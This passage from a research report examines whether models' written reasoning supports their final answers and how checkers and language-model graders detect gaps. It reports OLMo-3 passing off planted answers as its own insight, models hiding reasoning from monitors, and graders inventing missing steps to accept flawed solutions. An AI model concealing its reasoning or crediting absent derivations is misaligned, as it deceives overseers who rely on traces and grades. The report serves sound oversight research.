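These results make deliberate concealment an unlikely explanation for most unsupported endings. They are much weaker evidence against disguised gaps, which a model can produce without planning to conceal anything. A model that remembers 237 has no intermediate steps to suppress, and OLMo-3 presented planted answers as its own insight without being told to. OpenAI cautions that following style instructions is only a proxy for hiding a motive, and that training directly on the content of traces could make them less informative even if models' control over them stays low.

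### When the reader sees only a summary

An apparent gap in the written reasoning may not exist in the model's raw reasoning, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish. Anthropic's documentation says that the thinking text its API returns is "never the raw chain of thought" but a summary, and many of its models return no thinking text by default. An earlier version of the documentation explains that a different model writes the summary and that the reasoning model never sees it.

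The summarizing model can make a supported answer look unsupported by dropping a necessary step, or hide a gap in the reasoning by smoothing over a contradiction. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's summaries contain about a fifth as much text as the hidden reasoning. It also reports that in 9 of 18 traces by Claude Opus 4.8 on competition problems, the answer appeared in the hidden reasoning before the model derived it.

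This also weakens some of the evidence from hint experiments. Redwood Research had only summaries of the reasoning for the newest Claude models and every GPT and Gemini model, so the low rate of mentioning the hint could be partly due to the summarizer leaving mentions out. The same probably applies to the closed models that Dhoot and colleagues tested.

The 237 case doesn't have this problem, because the faulty derivation is in the response itself, which nobody summarized. The case where Claude Opus 4.6 got the central charge right without showing the "careful sign tracking" is less certain. If the model also reasoned in hidden text during that run, it may have tracked the signs there. The response still wouldn't support its answer, but the missing steps would exist in the hidden text.

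## How can an unsupported answer be detected, and how reliable are the graders?

Anyone with the full response can try to judge whether a derivation supports its answer, because this requires only the text. The check that needs the least compute recomputes the written equations, which takes milliseconds. A machine-checked proof needs the most and can take thousands of model calls.

### Recomputing the equations

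A calculator can show that 27,903 + 32,768 is not 237. *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a program that automates this kind of check. The program reads a model's text as it appears, picks out finished equations, and splits chains such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. It skips very short equations, those with a single symbol on one side (usually definitions), and those whose two sides contain different symbols (usually conditions to solve). For the rest, a computer algebra system substitutes numbers for any symbols and compares the two sides. Each check takes about 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

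If the models in the recorded cases wrote their steps as equations, these rules would give the following results.

| Written lines | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 27903 + 32768 = 237 | Flagged, because the left side is 60,671 |
| 28h² + 8h = 4h(2h + 1) | Flagged, because h = 1 gives 36 and 12 |
| n² + 1 = n + 1 | Flagged, although the model wrote that it isn't true for all n |
| I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4) | Skipped as a definition, and true in any case |
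| c/2 = 1, then c/2 = −6λ² + 6λ − 1 | Skipped, because the sides contain different symbols |
| S = 24, then a boxed 48 | Skipped, and neither line is a false equation |
| 60 − 90 = −30, then 120 ÷ 30 = 4 | Passed, because both equations are true |

The check catches a jump only if the model writes it as a false equation. Comparing the last derived value with the boxed answer would also catch the 48. Neither check would detect that the model subtracted the empty set twice in the divisor problem, because the equation 27,904 − 1 = 27,903 is correct.

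On a set of symbolic mathematics problems, the program found a false equation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on which of three open models wrote them. It also flagged many right answers. For Qwen3-30B, it flagged more than half of all answers, so even if it caught 72% of the wrong ones, it must have flagged at least two fifths of the right ones. Some of those flags probably mark errors the model later corrected, or equations that hold only under the problem's assumptions. A false equation somewhere in a trace is therefore weak evidence of an unsupported ending, but it is much stronger evidence if it appears in the last line before the answer.

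Elimelech and colleagues designed the program to correct errors while the model writes. When a check fails, the program deletes everything after the false equation, adds a note that the two sides differ, and lets the model continue. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

Small design choices affect what an arithmetic check misses. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) accepts a solution if at least 80% of its readable calculations are correct. A solution with four correct calculations and a false last one scores exactly 80% and passes. A solution with no readable calculations passes by default, so this check can't catch a guessed final answer that the model justifies only in words.

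Rounding can cause false alarms when a program checks arithmetic. To avoid them, *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering reasoning, flags a result only if it isn't a correct rounding of the recomputed value. It would accept 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.9526 but not 0.95300. The check raised no flags on the 6,875 calculations it parsed in 2,250 reference solutions. It can't assess concepts, so *EngTrace* passes the remaining steps to a language model.

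### Asking a grader

A language model can read the prose that an equation checker skips. Liu and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 this way for quantum field theory, and Rahman and colleagues used o3. But a grader that can solve the problem itself may fill in a missing argument instead of flagging the gap.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested how well graders detect bad reasoning when the answer is right. They took problems with sound solutions, mostly from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems), and damaged either the problem or the solution but kept the original answer. Their Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR) set contains 1,001 cases with four kinds of flaw.

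| Planted flaw | Cases | What changed | Does the answer follow from the text? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing premises | 258 | The problem omits a fact that the solution still uses | Yes, if the reader grants the invented premise |
| Shuffled reasoning | 259 | The steps are in random order | Yes, once the reader reorders them |
| Missing reasoning | 228 | An essential step is gone | No, though a reader can often supply the step |
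| Circular reasoning | 256 | The solution asserts its conclusion in academic language | Usually no |

The last column uses this report's definition of support, which is narrower than the study's definition of valid reasoning. Only the last two kinds of flaw resemble an unsupported answer.

One control set paired sound reasoning with right answers, and the other paired flawed reasoning with wrong answers. Each had 861 solutions. Graders marked each solution from 0 to 3, following a rubric with six worked examples, one of which gives a shuffled solution only 1 point. Sun and colleagues counted a mark as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got less than 3. They tested nine models and 195 people in the US as graders, and also had them solve problems.

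| Task | Nine models | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Accept sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5–96.6% | 83.1% |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4–99.9% | 80.3% |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% |

The models did well on both controls, but a grader could pass those just by checking the answer. On VAIR, OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, at 25.2%. GPT-5 scored 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro about 79% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. The newest models are much better than those of 2024 and 2025, but even the best gave full marks to about one flawed solution in six.

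The comparison with people isn't quite fair to the models, because people saw only grade-school problems, while the models' scores include the MATH problems, on which the models did worse. People also rejected about 17% of sound solutions, so some of their 74.5% may come from stricter grading. Claude Fable 5 did better than people at both accepting sound solutions and rejecting flawed ones.

The models caught most circular reasoning but did poorly on missing steps, where people were also close to chance. In a separate test with a pass-or-fail verdict, three open models caught 88% to 100% of circular solutions but only 14% to 41% of those with a missing step. These results suggest that graders will catch most blatant assertions but overlook many short gaps.

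In one missing-step problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution gives 40 miles as the distance left after the first stop, then 25 miles as the distance between stops, without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but gave full marks, reasoning that the student must have used the 15 miles internally. That guess is plausible, but the grader's task was to judge the written solution.

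GPT-6 Astra was similarly generous to a circular solution about Jeff, who has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and declares that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra treated this as equivalent to

t + 2t = 60, so 3t = 60 and t = 20

and gave it 3 out of 3, although the student never wrote or solved that equation. The mark is less absurd than it sounds, because the solution does say that 20 and its double make 60. A guess followed by an adequate check can support an answer, so this example is a borderline case of an unsupported one. The grader still credited the student with a derivation that wasn't there.

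### Why a right answer misleads graders

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the problem to answer confirmation bias, in which a grader that can solve the question finds that the solution's answer is right and then grades the reasoning more leniently. They tested this explanation in three ways.

Claude Haiku 5.5 classified the graders' written reasoning. The graders often solved the problem themselves, then missed the flaw or made up an excuse for it. The excuses largely disappeared when the answer was wrong. These labels are approximate, since they matched a person's labels only about three quarters of the time.

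Next, they trained a probe to tell from a grader's activations whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The probe was trained on solutions the grader had judged correctly. For gpt-oss-20b, it was about 89% accurate on new solutions of this kind, but less than 50% accurate on flawed solutions that the model had judged valid. As the model wrote its evaluation of these flawed solutions, its activations increasingly resembled those for valid ones.

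The third test used activation patching to change the answer inside the network while the prompt still showed the right one. The researchers took flawed solutions that an open model had accepted and made copies with the answer increased by 1. They recorded the model's activations at the answer in each copy, then inserted them while the model was grading the original. Across four models, this changed 52% to 86% of the verdicts from correct to incorrect.

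This is strong evidence that the answer influences the verdict. It doesn't show that the model starts noticing the flaw once the right answer is gone, because a wrong answer is itself a good reason to reject the solution. In one published case, gpt-oss-20b rejected a patched solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and didn't object to the empty reasoning that led to it.

One possible remedy is to hide the final answer from the grader, ask it what value the derivation supports, and have a program compare that value with the hidden answer. A strong grader might still solve the problem and report its own answer, so the instructions would have to limit it to the written steps.

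The VAIR results have several limitations. The problems are mostly at school level, and the researchers planted the flaws. A real failed derivation may contain pages of abandoned attempts, which could make the failure more obvious or make the faulty step harder to find. For closed models, the researchers analyzed summaries of the graders' reasoning, and they ran the activation experiments only on open models. They also didn't test whether outcome rewards cause the bias, although they suspect so.

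### Stricter instructions

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models as graders on three collections of model-written proofs for olympiad-level problems. The models that wrote the proofs had made the errors in them, and human experts had graded the proofs. The graders' balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

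The smaller models were more likely to accept flawed proofs. In one case, gpt-oss-120b made up a missing justification and then accepted the proof, much as GPT-6 Astra supplied Jeff's equation. When Naik and colleagues asked for three verdicts on the same proof, the smaller models also contradicted themselves more often than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

Telling a grader to be strict doesn't necessarily help. When one prompt required a rigorous check of every step, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs. But they also rejected many correct ones, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3 percentage points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader checking one step at a time may miss how a later part of the proof resolves an apparent problem.

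A better prompt used the grader's tendency to fill gaps by telling it to try to repair the proof and to reject the proof if any repair was necessary. The researchers eventually combined eight prompts, running one of them five times, and accepted a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts were favorable. On one collection, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, but it required 12 model calls per proof.

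### How many flags are correct?

Even a good grader can produce more false alarms than correct flags when unsupported answers are rare. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 correct answers are unsupported. A grader that catches 80% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones would produce 40 correct flags and about 48 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
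| Unsupported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |
| Total | about 88 | about 912 | 1,000 |

Fewer than half of the flags are correct, because sound answers outnumber flawed ones 19 to 1, which leaves many more to flag by mistake. These hypothetical rates are close to those of the best grader on VAIR. Claude Fable 5 caught 83.4% of the flawed solutions, and no model marked down more than 9.5% of the sound ones.

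The same grader's flags would be correct far more often on harder problems with more unsupported answers. If 400 of the 1,000 answers were unsupported, it would flag 320 of them and 30 of the sound ones, so about 91% of its flags would be correct.

Counting flags also gives a misleading rate. In the original example, the grader flags 8.75% of answers although only 5% are unsupported. If r is the true share and q the flagged share, then

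q = 0.80r + 0.05(1 − r)

so r = (q − 0.05)/0.75. Putting in 0.0875 gives back 0.05. This correction requires good estimates of both error rates, which means having experts label a sample of similar problems. If the true false-alarm rate were 7% instead of 5%, the corrected estimate would be too high by about half.

A second grader could recheck the flagged answers. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first grader's, about 32 unsupported answers and 2 or 3 sound ones would remain flagged. But language models probably make related mistakes. Answer confirmation bias, for example, could lead both to pass the same missing step. The second grader also wouldn't see the 10 unsupported answers that the first one missed, because it would recheck only flagged answers.

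### Finding the first faulty step

A grader can judge a whole solution correctly for the wrong reason, so a more demanding test is to have it find where the reasoning fails. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. More than three quarters of the problems were open-ended, so a grader usually couldn't rely on matching a known answer.

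A step was labeled correct only if it had enough justification and didn't depend on an earlier mistake. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 graders and scored each one as 2ab/(a + b), where a is the share of correct items it accepted and b is the share of wrong items it caught. Random guessing on single steps scores about 50, and a grader that accepts everything scores 0.

| Grader | Single steps | Whole solution | First error |
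| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

All of these graders date from 2025 or earlier. The weaker ones accepted nearly every step. Llama's scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and caught only about 10% of wrong ones. Most models were also worse at locating the first error than at judging the whole solution.

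When the grader labeled every step and the first one it rejected was taken as the first error, GPT-5's first-error score rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but some weaker models did worse. Longer reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120b's single-step score from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. For gpt-oss-20b, taking a majority vote over several short attempts made little difference.

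In an olympiad solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it as though it held in general, an error that closely resembles the Miracle Step in the functional equation problem. Human experts rejected the step, but the grader Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the generalization. Pandit and colleagues found that this grader repeatedly accepted partial or poorly justified claims.

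The Qwen model in the table is a process reward model, which scores each step in a solution. Three such models that Sun and colleagues tested also did worse on VAIR than on the control sets. The 7-billion-parameter version caught 91% of circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step. The way developers label the training data may be one cause. They commonly have a model finish the solution several times from a given step, then score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A capable model can reach the right answer despite a gap, so the step before or after the gap can get a high score.

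Graders have similar trouble with text-based questions, though the errors are different. *GRACE* tests graders on whether each step follows from a supplied passage, using human-labeled cases on which three language models had disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 81.5. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are unsupported with the share of unsupported steps that the grader flags. Giving graders a list of error types helped. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 with the list and 68.8 without it.

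The first faulty step may not be the point where the written reasoning stops supporting the answer. In the divisor problem, a grader could correctly identify the extra subtraction as the first serious error and never mention the false sum, because the strict labels of *Hard2Verify* already mark every line that depends on that error as wrong. To detect unsupported answers, a grader must separately check whether each step follows from the lines written before it, even if those lines are false.

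### Tracking what the model has established

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly by keeping a record of what a trace has established. A language model first translates each step into an operation, such as deriving a result, assuming a case, rejecting a case or committing to an answer. An ordinary program then adds the operation to a tree of results and open cases. The program can also check whether the recorded results and the problem's rules allow each new step.

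In one logic puzzle about who lives in which house, a small Qwen model split the problem into two cases and later wrote a line that contradicted its assumption for the first case. The line looked reasonable by itself, and a process reward model missed it. The reward model instead flagged the later step in which Qwen correctly rejected that case. ARBOR caught the contradiction because its tree still contained the assumption.

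Human annotators confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as unsupported deductions and 9% of those that the process reward model flagged. ARBOR found 80% of the confirmed errors and the process reward model found 9%. These recall figures are probably too high, because the confirmed errors included only steps that at least one tested method had flagged.

One of ARBOR's categories, premature finalization, sounds much like a terminal guess. It covers answers that contradict the task or the model's established results. But the program checks for it by testing whether the committed answer is correct and complete, so a correct guess would probably pass. Testing for correctness also partly explains why traces with premature finalization had about ten times the odds of ending in a wrong answer.

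ARBOR works only for problems in which a program can represent every possible state. Li and colleagues tested it on logic grids, arithmetic puzzles and simple planning tasks, but excluded mathematical proofs because a program can't easily represent a proof's state. They adapted the translation step to Qwen3 models. The method therefore couldn't yet trace Opus 4.6's failed attempts at the integral.

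### Requiring a machine-checked proof

A proof-checking language such as Lean can rule out errors that a human or model grader might miss. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Magenta*, built a system that starts with an ordinary mathematics problem and tries to end with a Lean proof of the answer:

1. A model writes a solution and an answer.
2. Another model translates the problem and answer into a formal theorem.
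3. A judge, also a language model, decides whether the theorem matches the original problem.
4. A proving model writes a formal proof, using the written solution as a plan.
5. Lean checks the proof, and an added filter rejects it if it changes the theorem or uses *sorry* to skip a step.

If the proof fails, the judge decides whether to repair the Lean code or ask for a new solution. With this system, each of four solving models got a verified answer to all 93 problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and a 2026 Harvard–MIT competition. The system also solved all six IMO 2026 problems with a solving model that has only 7 billion parameters.

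This takes much more compute than recomputing an equation. On AIME 2026, an open translation model needed up to about 120 attempts before the judge accepted a theorem. The open proving model made about 300 internal calls for a typical problem and about 3,000 for the hardest.

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal theorem, but not that the theorem matches the original problem. For example, a translation of the divisor problem might omit the requirement that m/n be in lowest terms. Someone could then use 27,904/32,768 to give a valid proof that an answer of 60,672 is possible, even though that answer is wrong for the original problem.

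Leang and colleagues measured this risk by switching off the judge that compares theorems with problems. On 30 AIME problems, the system returned 11 verified proofs, 5 of which (45.5%) certified a wrong answer. With the judge on, it returned 19, all with the right answer. The numbers are small, but they show that the formal guarantee depends on a fallible grader.

Even a perfect translation wouldn't show that the model's written solution supports its answer. Suppose the system received the faulty derivation that ends in 237. The translated theorem would be true, and the proving model could find its own valid proof. The system could then return the faulty derivation alongside a correct certificate. On the IMO problems, Leang and colleagues found gaps between the written explanations and the formal proofs, and they added another language model to look for such gaps.

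To test formally whether a derivation supports its answer, someone would have to translate the derivation line by line and prevent the prover from replacing its steps. A missing step would then make the proof fail. The translator would also have to preserve any gaps and mistakes, even though the usual aim is to produce a proof that works.

### Why a supported answer can still be unfaithful

All of these methods evaluate the text, or a mathematical claim taken from it, rather than how the model produced the answer. *GRACE* also distinguishes whether a supplied passage supports a step from whether the step reflects the model's own process, and it measures only the first.

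A sound solution recited from memory would therefore pass all these checks, even if the model did not use the written steps. An arithmetic check would also reject a trace that faithfully records a mistake, such as a wrong product that the model used to get its answer.

Showing that a trace is faithful also requires evidence about the model, from experiments that alter the trace or read the activations. The direct-answer and changed-number tests can help.

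Support checks can help researchers choose which traces to test in these ways. In the invented example, testing only the 88 flagged traces would take far less work than testing all 1,000. But this would miss traces in which the model built a convincing derivation around an answer it already had, so researchers would also need to test a random sample of the traces that passed.
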